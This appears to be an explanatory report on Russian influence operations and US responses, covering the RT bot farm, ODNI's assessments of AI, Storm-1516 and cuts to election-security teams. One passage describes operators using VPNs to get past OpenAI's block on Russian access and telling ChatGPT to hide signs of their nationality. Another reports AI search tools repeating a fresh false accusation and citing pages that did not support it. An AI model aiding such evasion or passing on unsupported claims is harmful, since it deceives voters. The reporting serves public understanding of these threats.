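The two operations also did different work. The Internet Research Agency's staff wrote blogs, made memes and ran Facebook groups. The bots passed on videos of Putin, which didn't replace the work those people had done.

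The claim is more convincing about AI in general. The 2024 paper found that language models could reliably write the material such operations need. It also cites Hanley and Durumer, who found that the number of machine-written articles rose by 474% on disinformation websites between January 2022 and May 2023, compared with 57.3% on mainstream sites. So the Times was right that the writing had become cheap to produce, but the bot farm was a poor example.

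### How many people saw the posts

Abbott's account, which posted the "gifts" video, had 23 followers, the only audience figure in the court papers. Talking Points Memo found it in the search affidavit and noted that the FBI gave no reach for the hundreds of other accounts. Neither the release nor the advisory gives figures for views, likes or reposts of the bots' messages. NPR reported that it wasn't clear how many people had followed the accounts or interacted with them, and that X didn't answer its questions. *DOJ Disrupts Suspected Russian Bot Farm* (Morgan, 2024) reports that the Justice Department hadn't responded by publication to The Epoch Times's request for more information about the accounts' activity.

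Courthouse News' *Feds launch crackdown on Russian social media bots* mistakenly gave a much larger number, reporting that the accounts posting propaganda "boasted more than 100,000 followers", most of them bots. In the advisory, that figure belongs to the accounts that the bots followed. Abbott could follow a famous senator without having any followers.

A bot with 23 followers can still reach more than 23 readers, because people who have never heard of the account may see its replies under a politician's post. At least one of the bots replied this way. *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University analysis of a different network of AI-run accounts on X, gives some idea of how many people such replies reach. Those accounts averaged 23.8 followers, most of them apparently fake, and posted only replies, yet a typical post received several dozen views. The whole network had collected 2,453 reposts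 and 3,131 likes by mid-September. If RT's bots did about as well, some Americans saw their posts, but few saw any particular one. The documents don't show whether any reader changed their mind.

### Who removed the accounts

The Times reported that the Justice Department, working with foreign governments and X, "took down" the 968 accounts. The department itself announced that it had seized the two domains and searched the accounts. A search warrant lets investigators obtain data about an account but doesn't remove it. X itself had found and suspended "a significant number" of the bots before the government acted, and it then voluntarily suspended the rest for breaking its terms of service.

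Myers and Barnes quoted the line about voluntary suspension further down in their article, so their readers could work this out. Other outlets were less accurate. Defense One, for example, reported that the government had seized some of the accounts and X had suspended the others, apparently because the release refers to X suspending "the remaining" bots. Nobody has published how many of the 968 accounts were still active by the July action, so the number measures the network that the FBI identified but is little guide to how much of it the announcement stopped.

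The government took over the two domains itself. On 27 June a federal court in Arizona had issued warrants ordering the registrar, Namecheap, to redirect them to servers controlled by the FBI. The domains were a clever target because the whole system depended on email. Without them, the operators could no longer receive X's confirmation codes at those addresses or use the addresses to register new bots. An FBI official predicted "a significant impact". But the operators could buy another domain for a few dollars and start again.

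The department used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the money-laundering laws, as it later did against Doppelganger. According to Morgan, the department also objected that the RT editor hadn't cleared the purchases with the Treasury's sanctions office. Investigators needed to show only probable cause to get the warrants, a far lower standard than for a conviction. Since the release bases the sanctions violation on the FSB's use of the domains, the legal case relied on the FSB connection, the part of the story with the least public evidence.

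The advisory was meant for other platforms. As of June 2024 Meliorator worked only on X, but its code referred to Facebook and Instagram. The agencies published the network's internet addresses and urged companies to check that a human creates and runs each account, much as banks check their customers' identities. They also recommended watching for suspicious user agent strings, the text with which a browser identifies itself to a website. Meliorator had given all its bots the same string, which could help platforms find them. The agencies also recommended turning on multi-factor authentication by default, but this seems less useful here. It protects real users from account theft, whereas the bots' operators controlled the mailboxes that received the codes.

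Myers and Barnes saw X's cooperation as a sign that the company would work with federal authorities despite Elon Musk's promises of a public square free of government interference. One case is weak evidence for that, since any platform has its own reasons to delete fake accounts, and X declined to discuss its role.

### Drug seizures and jet packs

Bret Schafer of the German Marshall Fund welcomed the news but compared it, in the Times report, to drug seizures at the American border. He said the authorities catch some campaigns but probably miss many more. That is a guess, since no one can count undetected campaigns. But his comparison captures how little a seizure hurts the other side, a point Simonyan had made herself. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Bots Without Borders* (2026), Ilya Klishin argued that Russia deliberately builds its propaganda machine out of replaceable parts, so that damage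 to its infrastructure doesn't weaken its influence. A senior NATO official told Myers and Barnes that the joint action had a more modest aim, which was to show Putin "that we know what's happening".

Emily Harding of CSIS was more worried about Washington. She called American defences "anemic at best" and wrote that the United States was crawling while its adversaries "just strapped on a jet pack". She thought the State Department's Global Engagement Center and ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, which both worked on foreign propaganda, were small and understaffed, and that the rules on what agencies could do were unclear and sometimes contradictory. She wanted platforms to use AI to flag odd behaviour and people to investigate it, and Congress to give government teams more freedom and better tools.

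Harding's best evidence was that the authorities had seized the domains only after two years of work on the bot farm. X had already found many of the bots, which fits her point that the government depends largely on industry. She was less careful in describing the threat. She counted "over 1,000 fake American profiles", but there were 968, and only some of them claimed to be American. She also predicted that within another two years a bot would be able to find the messages that worked best on a small group and send them to that group. Models can now do much of that, but the Doppelganger accounts that Alethea caught in October 2026 were still quote-posting the same material thousands of times without adding any text.

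## How officials judged AI's effect, and what became of their offices

The Justice Department disclosed the bot farm on 9 July 2024. The same day, an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, briefed reporters on foreign threats to the coming election. The official called AI a "malign influence accelerant" because it helped foreign governments tailor fake material, including audio and video, more quickly and convincingly. The Standard's *Russian election meddlers hurting Biden, helping Trump, US intelligence warns* reported the remark alongside news of the bot farm, but the official's examples came from Asia.

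The Washington Times (2024) reported that in Taiwan, China had probably made dozens of videos in which AI-generated newscasters read from a book of alleged scandals about a former president, and that software may have written the book. In India, millions of people clicked on AI-generated advertisements showing Prime Minister Narendra Modi and other politicians. The newspaper doesn't connect those advertisements to a foreign government, so they are better evidence of what the technology can do than of how hostile states had used it.

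This was probably the anonymous briefing that Myers and Barnes used in their bot farm article. ODNI was also starting a series of public updates, which its director announced in *Statement from Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines* (2024). Later that month, *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024* (2024) called Russia "the predominant threat to U.S. elections" and described Moscow's use of influence-for-hire firms, a description that fits SDA. The update mentioned "improved tools" for tailoring content, but not AI.

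### The September 2024 assessment

ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024), dated 23 September, said that generative AI was improving and speeding up parts of foreign influence operations, but that the agencies had not seen it "revolutionize" them. An official told reporters that AI was "not yet a revolutionary influence tool" and that "information operations are the threat, and AI is an enabler", according to *U.S. officials say Russia is embracing AI for its election influence efforts* (2024), an NPR story published by Michigan Public. Barnes does not appear to have written about this briefing. Lyngaas, who covered it for CNN, called the assessment a counterpoint to some of the hype about AI.

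ODNI said Russia had generated more AI content about the election than Iran or China, in text, images, audio and video. It added that varying amounts of this material had appeared and spread online. The ranking therefore reflects how much each country produced, and could include material that was never released.

One of ODNI's main Russian examples was a video that didn't need AI. Russian operatives had staged it with a woman who falsely claimed to be the victim of a hit-and-run by Kamala Harris, and a website posing as a San Francisco television station spread it. They had also altered recordings of Harris's speeches, using either AI or ordinary editing tools. Iran used AI to write social media posts and articles for fake news sites, in English and Spanish. Pro-China accounts used AI newsreaders and profile pictures to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion, though ODNI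 had found no Chinese AI operation aimed at the election's outcome.

ODNI said the danger would depend on whether foreign operators could get around the restrictions in AI tools without detection, develop sophisticated models of their own, and strategically target and distribute the material. The Washington Times (2024) quoted an official who said foreign operators were "behind in each of these three areas". ODNI's text joins the conditions with "and", but the newspaper quotes the official as saying "or". The difference matters because an operation can rent somebody else's model and pay popular accounts to spread the results, without building a model of its own.

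### What Storm-1516's stories did to the conversation

Later research supports describing AI as an "accelerant". A team led by Morgan Wack of Clemson University examined nearly 23,000 articles from DCWeekly.org, part of a Russian-backed propaganda network, published before and after its operators began using AI. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that the site's output doubled and its articles stayed as persuasive as before, but neither finding measures how many people read them.

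The best evidence of an effect on the public comes from a different study and has little to do with AI. It concerns Storm-1516, a group that DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) links to Russian military intelligence. The group invents a story and places it online. Paid influencers repeat it to communities inclined to believe it, and eventually ordinary users pass it on. Between July 2023 and December 2024, Storm-1516 released 11 false stories about luxuries supposedly bought by Volodymyr Zelensky or his wife, including a yacht, a Bugatti and a vineyard in France.

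Hardly anyone had written "Bugatti" in a post about Zelensky before the story came out, so the word can be used to track the story's spread. In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) followed 11 such stories through the release week and the four weeks on either side, which gave them 99 observations. Their model is y(i,t) = a(i) + B(t) + e(i,t), where y(i,t) is story i's share of the Zelensky conversation in week t and a(i) is its average share before release. B(t) is the average change across all 11 stories in that week and is zero before release, and e(i,t) is the unexplained remainder.

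They ran the model on X posts, Google searches, and a broader measure of posts accusing Zelensky of corruption. For the broader measure, the language model GPT-4o mini sorted a sample of 40,000 posts. It agreed with human coders on 73% of a test set of 299. It was usually right when it flagged a corruption claim, but it missed about four in ten of the claims the human coders found.

| Week | Share of Zelensky posts about the story | Share of Zelensky posts alleging corruption | Share of Zelensky searches about the story |
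|---|---|---|---|
| Average before release | Under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Week of release | +7.6 points | +6.8 points | +5.3 points |
| One week later | +0.9 points | No clear change | +2.5 points |
| Two weeks later | No clear change | No clear change | +0.8 points |
| Three and four weeks later | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

X averaged about 75,000 posts a day about the Zelenskys, so 7.6% would be about 5,700 posts a day. But the daily total ranged from about 15,000 to 570,000, and the same number of posts makes up a larger share in a quiet week. A real corruption scandal in the same week could also raise the figures in the middle column, though it would be unlikely to increase mentions of "Bugatti".

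Bots are a less likely explanation. The results stayed similar, or grew, when the researchers dropped the 20% of accounts with the fewest followers. Fake accounts on X also wouldn't explain the extra Google searches. The French government unit Viginum had traced 77 of Storm-1516's stories without finding widespread use of bots.

This is a measured effect on behavior, but a narrow one, limited to posting and searching. Earlier studies of foreign influence operations found no change in attitudes or votes. Warren and colleagues object that those studies compared people who had seen the original messages with people who hadn't, and so missed anyone who heard the story second-hand. They also argue that politicians may respond to what their supporters are discussing even if nobody has changed their mind. That is plausible, but they didn't test whether any legislator acted differently. Their example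 is Marjorie Taylor Greene's post of the yacht story. They attribute that story to Storm-1516, which strengthens the suspicion that SDA was recording another group's success as its own.

Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that "any marketing company would be proud of" such a share of the conversation. That share doesn't show whether the campaign changed what people believed or did. Even so, the result counts against extending Rid's argument about SDA to Russian operations in general. It also suggests that ODNI was right to make distribution one of its conditions, since Storm-1516 owed its reach mainly to influencers it paid. The study doesn't measure AI's contribution separately.

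### A caught operation and a fake accusation

The operators in the International Burke Institute case used VPNs to get past OpenAI's block on access from Russia and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian, but OpenAI still found them. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), they used ChatGPT mainly to write promotional posts, and one of them also generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels.

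The institute's website was cruder. The operators had copied 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled. Another article called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition", evidently because translation software had not translated the Slavic word for "traffic light".

OpenAI's figures measure reach. Typical posts got few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Three on the Brookings Breakout Scale, which covers campaigns on several platforms with some signs of reaching real audiences. OpenAI can only investigate its own customers, so its reports would not include operations that ran a model on their own computers.

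The fake video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, went much further. It appeared on X on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began, and falsely accused him of sexual assault. Software probably generated it. Jessica Brandt, a former head of ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account. One post got more than 1.3 million views, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026). Researchers at Graphika, Alethea and Clemson attributed the campaign to Storm-1516.

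The figure of 850,000 people for the Talarico video is better read as 850,000 views, because a view on X isn't necessarily a person. Meduza cites a Bloomberg investigation of Russian bots whose clips gained up to 200,000 views in the first hour and then none, with almost no likes or reposts. Nobody has reported the same pattern for the Talarico video.

The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several AI tools about the accusation. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated it, and AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention it. Brandt concluded that AI had become a way to distribute propaganda as well as make it. This was a change from September 2024, when ODNI expected operators to use prominent figures, fake accounts, fake news sites and staged leaks. Brandt also thought Storm-1516 might have benefited by accident. But NewsGuard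 tested only how the tools would answer, and no one has published how many voters asked them about the accusation.

Timing probably explains much of the failure. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All of them corrected the false premise. That falsehood was about two months old and fact-checkers had already debunked it, whereas the accusation against Talarico was less than a day old. GDI found a similar weakness on subjects that the mainstream press barely covers.

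Storm-1516 had already made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, in 2024. The Harris hit-and-run video needed a woman to perform on camera, but an operation can now use AI instead. It is unknown whether the accusation against Talarico lost him any votes.

### The cuts of February 2025

By the time of the Talarico video, the Trump administration had broken up most of the teams that warned the public in 2024. The first large cuts came within weeks of the inauguration. On 20 February 2025, Myers, Barnes and Sheera Frenkel reported in *Trump Dismantled The Government Fight Against Foreign Influence* that the administration had reassigned several dozen officials at the FBI and forced out others at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their elections.

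On 5 February, Attorney General Pam Bondi shut down the FBI's task force on foreign influence, which had about 30 staff, according to CNN. The bureau had created it after the 2016 election, and its agents told social media companies what foreign spies were doing on their platforms. CISA eliminated the positions of more than 130 people. More than a dozen of them had monitored foreign influence operations, and most of the others did other work. A spokeswoman for the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees CISA, said that the staff who had worked on disinformation were on administrative leave during a review.

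The cuts went well beyond work on false content. CISA suspended funding for a programme that coordinated election security among federal, state and local officials. NPR reported in *Efforts to fight foreign influence and protect elections in question under Trump* that a team of ten regional election security advisers was also on leave. CISA took down a "Rumor v. Reality" page about the voting process. One State Department official told the Times that some colleagues had been told to stop using the word "disinformation" in memos.

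Experts feared that the cuts would leave the United States defenceless against covert campaigns and embolden foreign governments. Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, a Democrat, compared them to closing the national weather and ocean agency before hurricane season. Lance Hunter, a professor at Augusta University, said the country would become more vulnerable. The Daily Herald's *Trump administration cuts teams that fight foreign election interference* reported similar alarm among state election officials.

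Myers and Barnes also cited a report in which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish research organisation, credited the government's warnings with blunting foreign influence in 2024. It is hard to show that the warnings had this effect. Journalists had fact-checked nearly all of Storm-1516's Zelensky stories, often quickly, yet Warren and colleagues found more than 27 posts supporting the corruption claims for every one debunking them. Warnings from intelligence agencies may work better, because the agencies can name the culprit, but nobody has measured this.

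### The administration's reasons

Trump and other officials argued that the government had violated Americans' free speech under the guise of fighting disinformation. Vice President JD Vance said the Biden administration had "bullied social media companies" into censorship. Bondi also cited the need to free resources for "more pressing priorities" and end the risk of "weaponization". Secretary of State Marco Rubio also cited free speech when he closed his department's office for countering foreign disinformation in April 2025, but he provided no evidence that the office had censored anyone, according to Security Management's *Trump Administration Shuts Down U.S. Office Tracking and Reporting Foreign Disinformation*. That office had succeeded the Global Engagement Center, whose mandate congressional Republicans had refused to renew.

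Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a progressive law institute, replied that officials seemed to "have drunk their own Kool-Aid" about a censorship industry. Officials who had worked on foreign influence said their work was nonpartisan and that they had avoided naming Americans who repeated foreign messages.

The censorship argument is strongest against CISA. During Trump's first term, the agency reported false posts about voting to social media companies, and a company may find it hard to ignore a government report. CNN notes that election officials of both parties had urged CISA to report the posts. The argument is weaker against a task force that tracked foreign spies, and it doesn't explain why the administration suspended people who helped counties protect their computers.

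Vance also argued in Europe that if a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign digital advertising could destroy a democracy, it "wasn't very strong to begin with". The studies that found no change in votes or attitudes lend this some support. But advertising is only one method. Vance had repeated the yacht story on a podcast in 2023, and those studies would miss that kind of indirect influence.

### The Foreign Malign Influence Center and the secret operations

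The Foreign Malign Influence Center, which ODNI had set up in 2022 to coordinate intelligence on foreign influence operations, lasted a few months longer. In the days before the 2024 vote, it had used intelligence about fake Russian videos of election fraud to prepare public statements. One video appeared to show someone destroying mail-in ballots in Pennsylvania, and Just Security's *What Just Happened?* credits the center with helping officials of both parties debunk it quickly.

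On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that other parts of the intelligence community would absorb the center's work. ODNI called the center "redundant", and Gabbard accused it of politicising intelligence. Just Security replied that the center had also publicised Iran's efforts against Trump, and had never recommended censoring a source or told citizens what to believe. By law the center can't formally close until 2028, so "reduction" is more accurate than CNN's description of the change as a closure, although the distinction may make little practical difference.

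Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee, was confident that the agencies would still detect foreign operations and warn policymakers. His assurance did not cover the public, and CNN found it unclear which agency would now warn voters. ODNI had lost more than 500 people, about 30% of its staff, by August 2025, and CISA lost about a third of its workforce, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026). The Brennan Center also wrote that foreign operations had used AI in 2024 to increase their "reach and sophistication", though the claim about reach goes beyond what ODNI had found.

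In January 2026 CNN revealed that Cyber Command had targeted the servers and key staff of at least two Russian companies weeks before the 2024 election. The companies were publishing false stories for voters in six swing states. In one case Cyber Command planned to knock out servers in a European country. CNN didn't name the companies, but one had held strategy meetings with Kremlin officials, according to an FBI affidavit, a description that fits SDA. The operation followed the Justice Department's public seizure of the trolls' web addresses.

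One person briefed on the operation said it had slowed the Russians down, but they still produced content through Election Day. As with the 2018 operation that Barnes reported, the evidence of success comes from an anonymous source. An attack on a server may delay a false story, but unlike a public warning, it can't alert voters who have already seen it.

The United States can still respond with military operations. Trump fired the head of Cyber Command, General Tim Haugh, in April 2025, but Joshua Rudd, the nominee to replace him, told senators that the electoral process had "got to be safeguarded". Haugh said cuts outside Cyber Command had left the government with fewer ways to punish or expose foreign operations.

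### The 2026 midterms

The intelligence agencies kept watching Russia. According to Meduza, the classified report that Jim Himes and Mark Warner described in October 2026 also covered Moscow's use of AI tools. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that both lawmakers said their access to intelligence had improved under the new director, Jay Clayton. This counts against the fear that the cuts would leave Washington unable to track Russia's activity.

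Much of the public detail came from outside the government. Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, warned in early September about AI-generated videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher seemed to urge people not to vote for Democrats. Meduza credited US intelligence in its headline with tracing these videos to Russia, but its article attributes the finding to Bot Blocker. Researchers told Bond (2026), in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*, that Kremlin-backed groups were renewing tactics from earlier elections.

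Fifteen days before the 2024 vote, ODNI's public *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) told voters to expect more foreign posts, some of them probably AI-generated. The comparable assessment in 2026 was classified.
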